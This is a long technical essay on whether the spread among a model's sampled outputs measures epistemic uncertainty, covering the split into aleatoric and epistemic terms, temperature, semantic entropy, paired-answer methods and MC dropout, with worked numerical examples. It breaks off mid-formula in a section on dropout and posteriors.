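# Does disagreement between a model's sampled outputs measure what the model does not know?

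## What disagreement between samples is, and the two kinds of uncertainty behind it

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how far a user should rely on a particular prediction. A common technique is to run a model several times on the same input, with some source of randomness, and measure how much the outputs differ. Developers usually interpret close agreement as confidence and wide scatter as a sign that the model lacks knowledge about that input. They often report the scatter as "epistemic uncertainty".

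One such system estimates how much oxygen reaches a baby's brain around birth. The network in *Automatic photoacoustic monitoring of perinatal brain hypoxia with superior sagittal sinus detection* finds a large vein in photoacoustic images (images made from the sound that tissue gives off when a laser pulse warms it), and software calculates the oxygen saturation of the blood there. The network has dropout layers, which switch off randomly chosen units. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, but the researchers left it on and ran the network 400 times for each data point. The runs placed the vein in slightly different spots and so produced slightly different oxygen values. The researchers called the standard deviation of these values, ε, the "model uncertainty" and converted it into a confidence score for the clinician with the formula 1 − 2ε, so a standard deviation of 20%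 becomes 60% confidence.

That formula does not tie the 60% to how often the estimate is right. That is a matter of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The researchers also had to choose what share of the units drops out on each run, and a larger share would probably have produced a larger ε for the same image. So ε may measure what the network does not know about this brain, or it may mostly reflect the share they chose.

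A disagreement score is any number that summarises the spread of several outputs for the same input. The standard deviation above is one. Another is entropy, which is 0 when all outputs are the same and 1 bit when they split evenly between two alternatives. The score depends on which outputs count as different. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) put two diagnosis queries to language models 500 times each. In one configuration, Mistral Large returned three different strings, with an entropy of 1.145 bits. All three strings named the same clinical category, so the entropy over categories was 0.

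### Chance and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains even when the true data-generating process is known. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to risk and reliability analysis in engineering and gives sensor noise as a typical example, because it would persist however much data one collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which process or model is right, and suitable evidence could remove it.

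*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats the example of a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, which is roughly aleatoric uncertainty. Or she may estimate the chance at 20% but have too little data to be sure of that estimate, and this doubt is epistemic uncertainty. The difference matters to someone who can still gather more information, such as by collecting more training cases or ordering a second scan, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter to someone who has to act at once.

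Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires the idea of a posterior, which is the probability distribution over possible models given the training data. Training data rarely single out one model. The posterior is concentrated when the data leave few serious candidates and broad when they leave many. A learner that keeps only one model discards this information. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore assigns such a learner an epistemic uncertainty of 0, since the learner treats its own probabilities as exactly right.

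### Splitting the total

Let Y be the outcome for one fixed input. Let M be the model, which counts as random because nobody knows which model is right. For numerical outcomes, the law of total variance states:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

Var(Y) is the total variance of the outcome after averaging over all models. Var(Y | M) is the variance of the outcome under one model, and E[Y | M] is its mean under that model. The outer E and the outer Var on the right-hand side are taken over models, each weighted by its posterior probability. The identity follows because, under a single model, the average of Y² equals that model's variance plus the square of its mean. Averaging this over the models and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the two terms on the right.

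For outcomes that fall into categories, most researchers use entropy. H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of outcome y after averaging the models' predictions, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard split, which in the same notation is:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | M)] + I(Y; M)

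Here H(Y | M) is the entropy of one model's prediction, so the first term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. I(Y; M), the mutual information between prediction and model, is the average number of bits by which learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. It is 0 when all the models make the same prediction.

In both formulas, the within-model term is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions, and the between-model term is the uncertainty that comes from models predicting different things. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive the choice between variance and entropy from how mistakes are penalized. Squared error leads to variance, and logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened) leads to entropy.

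Now suppose that the outcome is yes or no and that the posterior gives each of two models a probability of one half.

| Chance of "yes" under the two models | Total entropy | Within-model term | Between-model term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0% and 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% and 50% | 0.881 bits | 0.734 bits | 0.147 bits |

Learning which model is right would remove none of the uncertainty when both models say 50%, and all of it when one says 0% and the other 100%. The averaged prediction is 50% in both cases, so a user who sees only the average cannot tell them apart. If the models instead say 90% and 50%, the average is 70%, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The models' individual entropies are 0.469 and 1 bits, with a mean of 0.734, and the remaining 0.147 bits come from the disagreement between them. So two models can differ by 40 percentage points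 while five sixths of the total uncertainty is within the individual models. Variance splits in a similar way if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, with 0.17 of the total 0.21 within the models and 0.04 between them.

Nobody can average over every possible version of a large neural network, so practitioners use an ensemble, a handful of models given the same input. Wimmer and colleagues note that training costs usually limit deep ensembles, whose members are trained separately, to five to ten networks. This leaves out some plausible models, which they expect to harm the between-model term most. The spread measured from S members is also too small, averaging about (S − 1)/S of its true value. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, correct for this by multiplying by S/(S − 1), which doubles the score of a two-member ensemble.

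### Why the two terms are not simply the two uncertainties

Calling the within-model term "aleatoric" and the between-model term "epistemic" would be reasonable if the runs were draws from the posterior and one of the candidate models matched the true process. Much applied work uses these labels. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, for example, Keerthana and Hussain (2026) ran a small network up to 200 times on each record with a dropout rate of 0.3 and reported the two parts under those names.

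The second condition fails more often than the labels suggest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that an error common to all members of an ensemble produces no disagreement. It is included in the members' average entropy, where it is mistaken for chance. In one of their examples, a predictor ignores the preceding text and gives each word its overall frequency in the language, yet its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Two such predictors would agree exactly, so the between-model term would be 0, but a model that took the text into account would be far less uncertain. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) make the same criticism in statistical terms in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*. They argue that methods that separate the two uncertainties tend to neglect model bias, the error that remains because the whole family of models has the wrong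 form.

Leakage also happens in the other direction. A blurred brain scan contains less information, which creates aleatoric uncertainty. But *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) observes that poor image quality also makes a scan unlike the training scans, and if the programs in the ensemble react differently to the blur, their disagreement rises. It concludes that entropy, variance and mutual information from an ensemble do not map easily onto either kind of uncertainty.

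Some of the confusion arises because "epistemic" has at least three senses in this literature. It can mean uncertainty that more data would remove, the mutual-information term itself, or distance from the training data, in which case an unfamiliar input is uncertain whatever the models predict. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the first two senses can conflict. The third has no direct link to disagreement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that neither dropout nor an ensemble explicitly compares an input with the training inputs. One therefore has to check whether the members diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

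In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show how far the definitions diverge when a learner has excluded all but two models, one predicting a probability of 0% and the other 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by mutual information, but close to its minimum if it is measured by how many models remain plausible. If it is measured by distance from the training data, it depends on how many training examples lie near this input.

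Wimmer and colleagues think that mutual information gets such cases wrong. A learner who knows nothing about a coin might treat every chance of heads from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The total uncertainty about the next flip is then 1 bit, of which the formula assigns only 0.28 bits to the between-model term and 0.72 to the within-model term. A learner who has narrowed the options to 0% and 100% surely knows more, yet gets a between-model term of 1 bit. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance. The arithmetic is correct, as they acknowledge, and mutual information may be enough for someone who only wants to know how much the right model would help with this one prediction, but it is a poor guide to how much the learner has learned.

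They also doubt that the two parts should simply add up. A learner with little data does not know how noisy the process is, so its estimate of the aleatoric part depends on how much it knows. They tested this on two standard image datasets, training on 1% to 100% of the available images. The noise in the images did not change, so an accurate estimate of it should have stayed the same. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew.

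Experiments at other laboratories suggest that the two estimates often carry much the same information. Kirchhof and colleagues cite results from a range of methods in which the rank correlation between the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" scores was between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning that the two scores ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. They also object that, for a chatbot, the uncertainty left by a vague question is irreducible if the system must answer immediately but reducible if it may ask the user what she meant. They still accept the two words as shorthand, provided that authors state which definition they use and for what purpose.

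Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and would replace the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They argue that these two words have to cover too many quantities: the model's current uncertainty, its uncertainty after unlimited data, the noise in the data, and the accuracy of the predictions. On their account, mutual information is only an estimate of how far the model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. They checked this estimate on models simple enough for exact calculation, with 1 to 1,000 observations, and found that it could be badly wrong when there were few observations. It more closely tracked how much the next observation would reduce the model's uncertainty about its parameters. That would explain why mutual information works well in active learning, where a system picks the next example for a person to label. For deployment, they say someone has to compare the model's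 predictions with outside data, because its uncertainty alone does not show whether to trust it.

### Where the randomness enters

These objections apply even when the runs are actually drawn from a posterior. In practice, the randomness can enter at seven places, most of which don't involve a posterior.

| Source of randomness | What differs from run to run | What fixes its size |
|---|---|---|
| Output sampling | The word or action drawn from the model's output probabilities | Temperature |
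| A generator's starting noise | The random pattern from which an image or motion generator begins | Variance of that noise |
| Dropout | Which units are off | Dropout rate |
| Weight or activation noise | Small random changes to the parameters, or to the signals inside the network | Perturbation strength |
| Altered inputs | The crop, rotation or rewording of the input | Perturbation strength |
| Training seed | The starting weights and the order of the training examples | Initialisation variance (for the starting weights) |
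| Training data | The examples from which each model learns | How much the training sets overlap |

Output sampling uses a single model, so in the formulas above all of the spread between its answers is within-model, even when ten answers from one language model differ widely. Only the last two rows involve separately trained models. Dropout and weight noise fall in between. Their runs use different networks, but those networks count as draws from a posterior only if one accepts that the injected noise imitates it.

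Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels* that the variance among dropout runs reflects epistemic uncertainty. They used 50 runs per image to grade an eye disease of premature babies, knee osteoarthritis and breast density. They chose the dropout rates (0.2, 0.2 and 0.1) empirically, with support from earlier literature, which is sensible because their final output was the average of the runs. If they had reported the variance as a measure of what the model does not know, its size would have depended partly on those rates.

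Spread can also be unintended. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) put the same questions to 13 models three times. The models chose the same answer in all three runs on between 92.30% and 100% of the questions, depending on the model. One model, JEV, gave the same answer on 98.11% of the questions but the same full set of probabilities on only 44.62%.

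Two tests apply to any disagreement score. The first is to change only the noise scale, meaning the temperature, dropout rate, perturbation strength or initialisation variance that somebody chose, and see whether the spread changes. The second is to change only the evidence and check the spread again. For the oxygen monitor, the first test means raising the dropout rate without changing the training images, and the second means keeping the rate and training on more images like the one in question. A measure of missing knowledge should hold steady in the first test and shrink in the second. A score that fails the first test may still have some use. If a higher dropout rate doubled every ε, the images would keep their order from most to least doubtful, but the confidence shown to the clinician would drop from 60% to 20% with no change in what the network had learned.

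## Sampling several answers from one fixed model

A developer who wants a disagreement score from a chatbot usually has only one set of weights. She asks the model the same question ten times, sampling each answer from the output probabilities, and measures how much the answers differ. All of that spread is within-model, because M has only one possible value and both versions of the between-model term are therefore 0. Var(E[Y | M]) is 0 because it is the variance of a constant, and I(Y; M) is 0 because with only one candidate there is nothing to learn about which model is right. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, prove a version of the split that holds for any concave measure of uncertainty, and the between-model term is 0 there for the same reason.

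The between-model term is 0 because there is only one model, and it would be 0 even if a second network trained on the same data answered differently. Drawing a thousand answers instead of ten improves the estimate of the within-model term but doesn't change the between-model term.

### What temperature does to the score

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network assigns every candidate token a number called a logit, and the software converts the logits z into probabilities:

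p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the logits, so the leading candidate gets nearly all the probability, while a large T makes the probabilities more equal. For simplicity, this example treats whole answers as the candidates and assumes there are two, with logits that differ by 2. The leading answer then has a probability of 98% at temperature 0.5, 88% at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2. The first column of results below gives the entropy in bits for this example, and the other two columns give it for two other questions.

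| Temperature | Two answers, logits 2 apart | Two answers, equal logits | One leading answer and 20 others, each 4 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The score changes from row to row even though the weights and the questions stay the same, so it fails the test of changing only the noise scale. This would be fairly harmless if every question had exactly two possible answers. The questions would keep their order, because a wider gap between the two logits means lower entropy at any temperature. With more answers, the order can change too. The question in the last column has the lowest entropy of the three at temperature 0.5 and the highest at temperature 1. The choice of temperature therefore partly determines which questions get flagged.

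Most systems have other settings that also affect the entropy. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability of p. With p at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.5, the leading answer in the first example exceeds 0.95 by itself, so the software never draws the other one and the entropy drops from 0.13 bits to 0. The extreme case is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that greedy decoding returns identical samples and an entropy of zero whatever the model's true uncertainty.

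### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 so that rewordings such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" would not count as disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues published a refined version in *Nature* in 2024.

To calculate semantic entropy, researchers first sample k answers from the language model at a temperature above 0. A second, smaller model, trained to detect entailment (whether one statement follows from another), then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. Each group's probability is either its share of the k samples or the sum of the probabilities that the language model assigned to the answers in it. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities. Some researchers divide it by log k so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

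*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. A model with half a billion parameters answered D, A, B, D and C in five samples at temperature 0.7. These answers can be grouped by letter, without an entailment model. D has a probability of 0.4 and A, B and C have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.92 bits, out of a possible log₂ 5 = 2.32. This exceeded Mudgal's threshold of 1.34 bits, the average entropy on practice questions that the model had answered correctly, so the software passed the question to a model six times the size, which chose B.

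(Mudgal also reports that the token probabilities for this question had an entropy of 0.000 bits. That is hard to square with the five letters, because a model almost certain of D would hardly ever give four different letters in five draws at temperature 0.7. The two figures may come from different prompts or settings.)

With free text, the grouping step can go wrong. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. A short answer does not entail a longer one with extra claims, so the entailment model put the answers in separate groups. The normalised entropy was therefore close to its maximum, although nearly all the samples agreed on the city. The researchers now cut each answer down to its final statement before grouping. Walha and colleagues object to all-or-nothing grouping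 because "extremely high" is closer in meaning to "somewhat high" than to "moderate", and replace it with a continuous measure of similarity.

### How well it finds errors

Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict which school maths problems a model would get wrong. They sampled ten answers to each of 250 problems from the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problem the model got wrong has higher entropy than a randomly chosen one it got right, where 0.5 is guessing. Semantic entropy reached 0.871 (95% interval 0.820 to 0.915), and 0.863 on a separate set of 150 problems, which is good for a method that needs no labelled examples.

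The same researchers also tested semantic entropy on a set of artificial sums, where it appeared to do just as well, reaching 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. They then scored each sum by its number of digits times its number of operations, which requires no model, and got 0.839 and 0.830. So on those sums, the ten samples added nothing to what the question already showed. For the school maths problems, the comparable measure was the number of calculation steps in the official solution, which reached only 0.649, so there the samples did carry information about the particular problem.

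A high score is also weaker evidence that a better-informed model would do better. When Pishehvar and colleagues used the entropy to pick out the problems that the small model got wrong and the 12-billion-parameter version got right, its AUROC fell to 0.734. Both models failed on 43% of the problems, and the small model's answers vary on those too.

Sampling has a second use, called self-consistency, in which the system returns the most common sampled answer. With this method, the small model's accuracy rose from 31% with three samples to 39% with ten. It works when correct answers agree and wrong ones differ from each other, which is also when semantic entropy is good at flagging errors.

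All of these models are much smaller than the strongest systems of 2026. I would not assume the 0.871 holds for a much larger model without a new test, because a larger model makes fewer errors and may make different kinds.

### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, they form one group with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is 0 and no threshold will catch the error. Mudgal found this problem with the same 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. On five sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions, the model got between 35% and 60% of the answers wrong, yet its semantic entropy stayed near zero, so the software had no basis for passing questions on. The study is small, with 20 to 50 questions per test, but its results differ strikingly from those of the other study, which used the same model, temperature and top-p setting. A likely reason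 is that the maths problems required several lines of working, which gave the samples room to diverge, while a one-letter answer leaves hardly any.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested semantic entropy on a harder case, TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Across four models, semantic entropy separated true from false answers with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60. The researchers compared it with probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal signals. They gave each model a question together with a true or a false answer, recorded the signals at the last token, and trained a probe to predict from them whether the answer was true. The probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. For Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy scored 0.58 and the probe scored 0.94. So a network's internal signals can contain information about an error that is missing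 from the spread of its answers.

The comparison is uneven, though, because a probe learns from labelled answers and semantic entropy does not. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing on other question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. The test may also be flawed. Samples drawn for a question give one entropy for that question, and if Cho and colleagues used it to score both the true and the false answer in a pair, it could not have told them apart, whatever the model knew. On ordinary questions, however, asking Qwen2-7B how likely an answer was to be true worked about as well as reading its internal signals.

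Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, avoided the problem with the pairs by having the models write their own answers. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on factual and exam questions in up to five languages. A classifier trained on internal signals beat both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, which scores how well a model's main answer fits its sampled ones. This classifier also depended on its training data, and did poorly in the other languages when trained only on English.

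### Why the spread is not simply chance

The results on the maths problems suggest that sampled answers can reveal missing knowledge, even though all the spread from a fixed model is within-model and the within-model term is usually labelled "aleatoric". A sum has one right answer, so the spread cannot reflect chance in the problem itself.

Developers train language models to minimise logarithmic loss on the next token. Suppose the training data contain tosses of two equally common kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the model has no information that distinguishes them. If it predicts heads with probability q, its average loss is −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), because half the tosses come up heads. This loss is lowest at q = 50%. Training therefore pushes the model towards the average over the cases it cannot distinguish, and its sampled answers vary because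 it lacks the information to identify the coin.

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) give the example of a calibrated model that predicts a 50% chance of heads. It may know that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. The entropy of its answers is 1 bit in both cases. Drawing more answers does not help distinguish the cases, because independent samples from identical distributions have identical statistics. Their other example is a request to describe digit 5641 of π. A model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it does not know the digit, or because it knows the digit and could equally well have answered "Sure, it's an odd number".

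It is wrong to call all of the spread among sampled answers either "aleatoric" or "epistemic". When a question has one right answer and the model is calibrated, nearly all the disagreement in meaning comes from missing knowledge. A model with no information about a digit of π would spread its answers evenly over ten possibilities, with an entropy of 3.32 bits, and looking up the digit in a reference book would remove all of that uncertainty. When a request has many acceptable answers, such as a request for a cat's name, most of the spread is just variety.

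This defence of sampling holds only if the model's probabilities stay close to those that training on log loss produces. Sampling at a temperature other than 1 changes them. Developers also usually train chat models further, often with rewards for correct answers, and different probabilities maximise such a reward. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers in those proportions, with an entropy of 0.97 bits, but the expected reward is highest when it gives the first answer every time. The entropy then falls to 0 although the model has learned nothing new about the question. Developers generally add terms that stop training from going that far, but the reward still pushes the model towards the repeated errors that semantic entropy does not detect.

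Some researchers try to separate the two parts by adding information to the prompt. Walha and colleagues, following a method by Hou and colleagues, have a language model rewrite a vague question in several clearer ways. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" becomes one question about teams and another about players. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the vagueness of the question explains the spread. Walha and colleagues call the spread between versions aleatoric and the spread within each version epistemic, the reverse of the usual labels. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the same subtraction, the total entropy minus the average entropy once the extra context is known, but treats the difference as a kind of epistemic uncertainty because more context would remove it. The labels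 differ because, as Kirchhof and colleagues argued about vague questions, the choice depends on whether the system may ask the user what she meant.

### Asking for a second answer

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) suggests another way to tell ignorance from chance. It treats epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that further answers from the same source would remove. For example, a teacher who has seen a student's answers to a very large set of questions can predict the next answer except for the student's random slips. One can therefore test for epistemic uncertainty by showing a model an answer and checking whether its prediction of the next answer changes.

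Johnson and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They collect two independent true answers to every question, such as labels from two people who looked at the same image. The model learns to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second given the first. They describe the second step as letting the model cheat. An expert gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's answer, so a model that changes its prediction after seeing the first answer must have lacked some knowledge. The method applies to the coins as follows.

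| | A coin known to be fair | A 90% or a 10% coin, which the model cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Predicted chance of heads after one head from the same coin | 50% | 82% |
| Estimated epistemic variance | 0 | 0.16 |

The 82% comes from the fact that one head makes the 90% coin nine times as likely as the other: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The variance in the last row is

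V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

where p(y) is the predicted probability of answer y, and p(y | y) is its predicted probability once the model has seen y as the first answer. For the second coin this gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The true chance of heads is always 40 percentage points from the prediction, and 0.4² is also 0.16. Johnson and colleagues prove that the two numbers match on average whenever the model is calibrated on pairs. In use, nobody has to supply a true answer, because the software puts the model's own candidate in the first slot and scores it again in the second.

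They also prove that the prediction is off by more than √(V/β) in at most a fraction β of cases. With V at 0.0001 and β at 5%, the prediction is within 4.5 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. With V at 0.16, the margin is 179 percentage points, which is larger than any possible error. The bound is therefore useful for confirming that a model knows a probability well, but it is a poor measure of how large the model's error is.

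For text, they use the ratio C = p(y) / p(y | y), where p(y | y) is the probability of the statement y after the model has seen y as a first answer. Suppose a model gives the statement "That is 7" a probability of 10%. If the model does not know the digit, and true answers always have the form "That is" followed by the digit, then seeing "That is 7" as the first answer raises the probability of a repeat to 100%, and C is 0.1. If the model knows that the digit is 7 and has ten equally likely ways of saying so, the probability stays at 10% after the first answer, and C is 1. The chance that the true process would never produce the statement is at most 1 − C, which is 90% in the first case and 0 in the second.

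In tests on images that more than 50 people had labelled, the best paired model estimated its average squared error as 0.054, close to the actual 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 when its actual error was 0.053. The researchers also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π. Its rate of false statements was usually a little below 1 − C, as the theorem requires. Filtering by C let through more answers, with fewer errors, than grouping the samples by meaning did. But C was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached about 10,000 on a few malformed answers.

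The method assumes that independent second answers are available and that the model is calibrated on pairs, including for the kinds of questions it gets in use. Both assumptions are hard to meet for a general chatbot. Most text on the internet has only one continuation, and if the second answer is copied from the first, the model learns that answers always repeat and appears ignorant about everything. "True" here refers only to the process that produced the training answers, so if both annotators share a misconception, a model can predict their answers perfectly and still be wrong about the world.

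Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that needs no special training. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts it to programming and describes the steps. The software adds one of the model's answers to the prompt, asks for another, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the mutual information between the earlier and later ones. This is 0 for the fair coin and 0.32 bits for the two coins. Knowing which coin it was would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so one extra answer provides only part of the missing information.

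The method requires the model's actual probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. More seriously, it relies on the assumption that the model responds to an answer in its prompt as it would to a report from an independent source. A language model may repeat a phrase because it is in the prompt, or avoid it because the prompt contains a request for something else, and either behavior would create mutual information unrelated to knowledge. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its mutual information and semantic entropy are both 0.

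The between-model term can also be estimated from one set of weights without comparing answers. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the squared length of the gradient of an answer's probability to measure how strongly that probability would react to small changes in the parameters. If a slight change in the weights would alter the prediction a lot, then models close to this one disagree with it. The squared length stands in for a variance over models only if every parameter is equally uncertain and independent of the others. Reading it as a variance also requires choosing how uncertain the parameters are, so this method needs a noise scale too.

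### How many samples are enough

Suppose a model would give an alternative answer 10% of the time. Ten independent samples all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Five samples miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring that probability below 5%. Ten identical answers are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that gives a different answer up to 26% of the time.

Small samples also underestimate high entropy. A model guessing a digit at random has an entropy of 3.32 bits, but an estimate from five samples cannot exceed 2.32 bits. An estimate from ten samples would reach 3.32 bits only if each digit came up exactly once, which would happen about 4 times in 10,000.

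A few samples may still be enough to rank questions. Pishehvar and colleagues repeated their maths test with three, five and ten samples and got AUROCs of 0.791, 0.865 and 0.862. AUROC depends on how the questions are ordered, and the first few samples establish most of that order. They also found that drawing fresh samples for the same questions could shift the result by 0.037, so small differences between published methods may be due to chance. With ten samples per question, their system cost 39% more than sending every question to the larger model, but with five it was slightly cheaper and somewhat more accurate.

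Someone who has to act on one answer is in a different position from a researcher who ranks 250. She can infer from a score of 0 on ten samples that the model rarely gives a different answer at this temperature. A hundred more samples that all agree would strengthen that inference without giving her more reason to think the answer is right.

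## How dropout, weight noise and altered inputs set the size of the spread

Sampling more answers from one fixed model does not show what a different but equally plausible model would have predicted. Training several models would, but it takes several times the compute. Many developers therefore disturb the one network they have by switching off some of its units, adding noise to its weights or internal signals, or altering its input. They then use the spread of the outputs as a substitute for the variation between plausible models. That spread depends on how strongly they disturb the network, and for a simple network a few lines of algebra give the exact relationship.

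### Dropout in a single layer

Take a layer with one output, which adds up the contributions of its units. Unit i has a signal x_i and a weight w_i, so it contributes c_i = w_i x_i. Dropout switches each unit off with probability p, independently of the others. Most software then divides the surviving contributions by 1 − p, which keeps the average output the same. The output on one run is

f = Σ d_i c_i / (1 − p)

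where d_i is 1 if unit i stays on and 0 if it is off. The variance of d_i is p(1 − p), and dividing d_i by 1 − p divides its variance by (1 − p)², which leaves p/(1 − p). Because the units drop out independently, their variances add:

Var(f) = p/(1 − p) × Σ c_i²

Suppose that three units contribute 1, 2 and 2. The average output is 5 at any dropout rate p, and the squared contributions sum to 9. At p = 0.1 the variance is 0.111 × 9 = 1, so the standard deviation is 1. At p = 0.5 the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. The spread triples with no change in the training data. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.31 is enough to double it. The oxygen monitor's confidence score might be similarly sensitive to its dropout rate.

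The sum of the units' squared contributions varies from input to input, so it could carry some information. It is large when the contributions are large and when they come from few units. A single unit that contributes 5 gives a sum of 25, while five units that contribute 1 each produce the same output but a sum of only 5. Contributions of 10 and −10 give a sum of 200, although they cancel to an output of 0. The sum does not depend directly on how many training examples resembled the input.

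### Whether dropout imitates a posterior

The calculation above keeps the weights fixed. In practice, developers usually train with the same dropout rate that they use afterwards, and there is a well-known argument that this makes the spread meaningful. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interprets dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference. The exact posterior over all the weights of a large network takes too much computation to find, so variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to it. In the family used for dropout, each unit's weights either keep their trained values or all become zero, with set probabilities. On this account, ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights is a search through that family.

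In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani call such a network "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the training data narrow down, and a deep one stacks several of them. The equivalence does not show how good the approximation is. If the engineer fixes the dropout rate, every distribution in the family has that rate and training can adjust only the weights, so even the best one may be far too wide or too narrow.

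Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop note that the spread does not shrink as data accumulate. Two years later, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer gave a short proof for the case where every training example is duplicated. Training minimises the average loss, which the copies do not change, so it arrives at the same weights and the same spread. But someone who repeated an experiment and got the same values would become more certain.

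They admit that the proof is somewhat contrived, since new data are never exact copies. It also keeps the weight penalty fixed, whereas under the Bayesian reading the penalty should weaken as data accumulate. Weakening the penalty doesn't fix the problem for dropout in the single layer, because it allows larger weights, which widen the spread. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) reports that dropout did not yield effective uncertainty estimates on a small curve-fitting problem.

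Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's calculation by working out which weights the training would settle on. Their network has K units with a constant signal of 1, and it learns to predict the average ȳ of its training values. After training, each unit contributes about ȳ/K, so the squared contributions sum to about ȳ²/K. For a large network, their result simplifies to

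Var(f) ≈ p/(1 − p) × ȳ²/K

This is the same formula as before, so the variance still depends on the dropout rate after retraining. The formula does not include the number of training examples. With 500 units and an average of 10, the predicted variance is 0.05 at p = 0.2 and 0.20 at p = 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 values with a standard deviation of 1 and measured variances of 0.058 and 0.214. When they raised the standard deviation of the training values to 10, the variances rose only to 0.076 and 0.249, probably because noisier training left the weights less equal.

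A true posterior behaves differently. For linear regression, Osband and colleagues give its covariance as

Cov = (XᵀX/s² + I/λ)⁻¹

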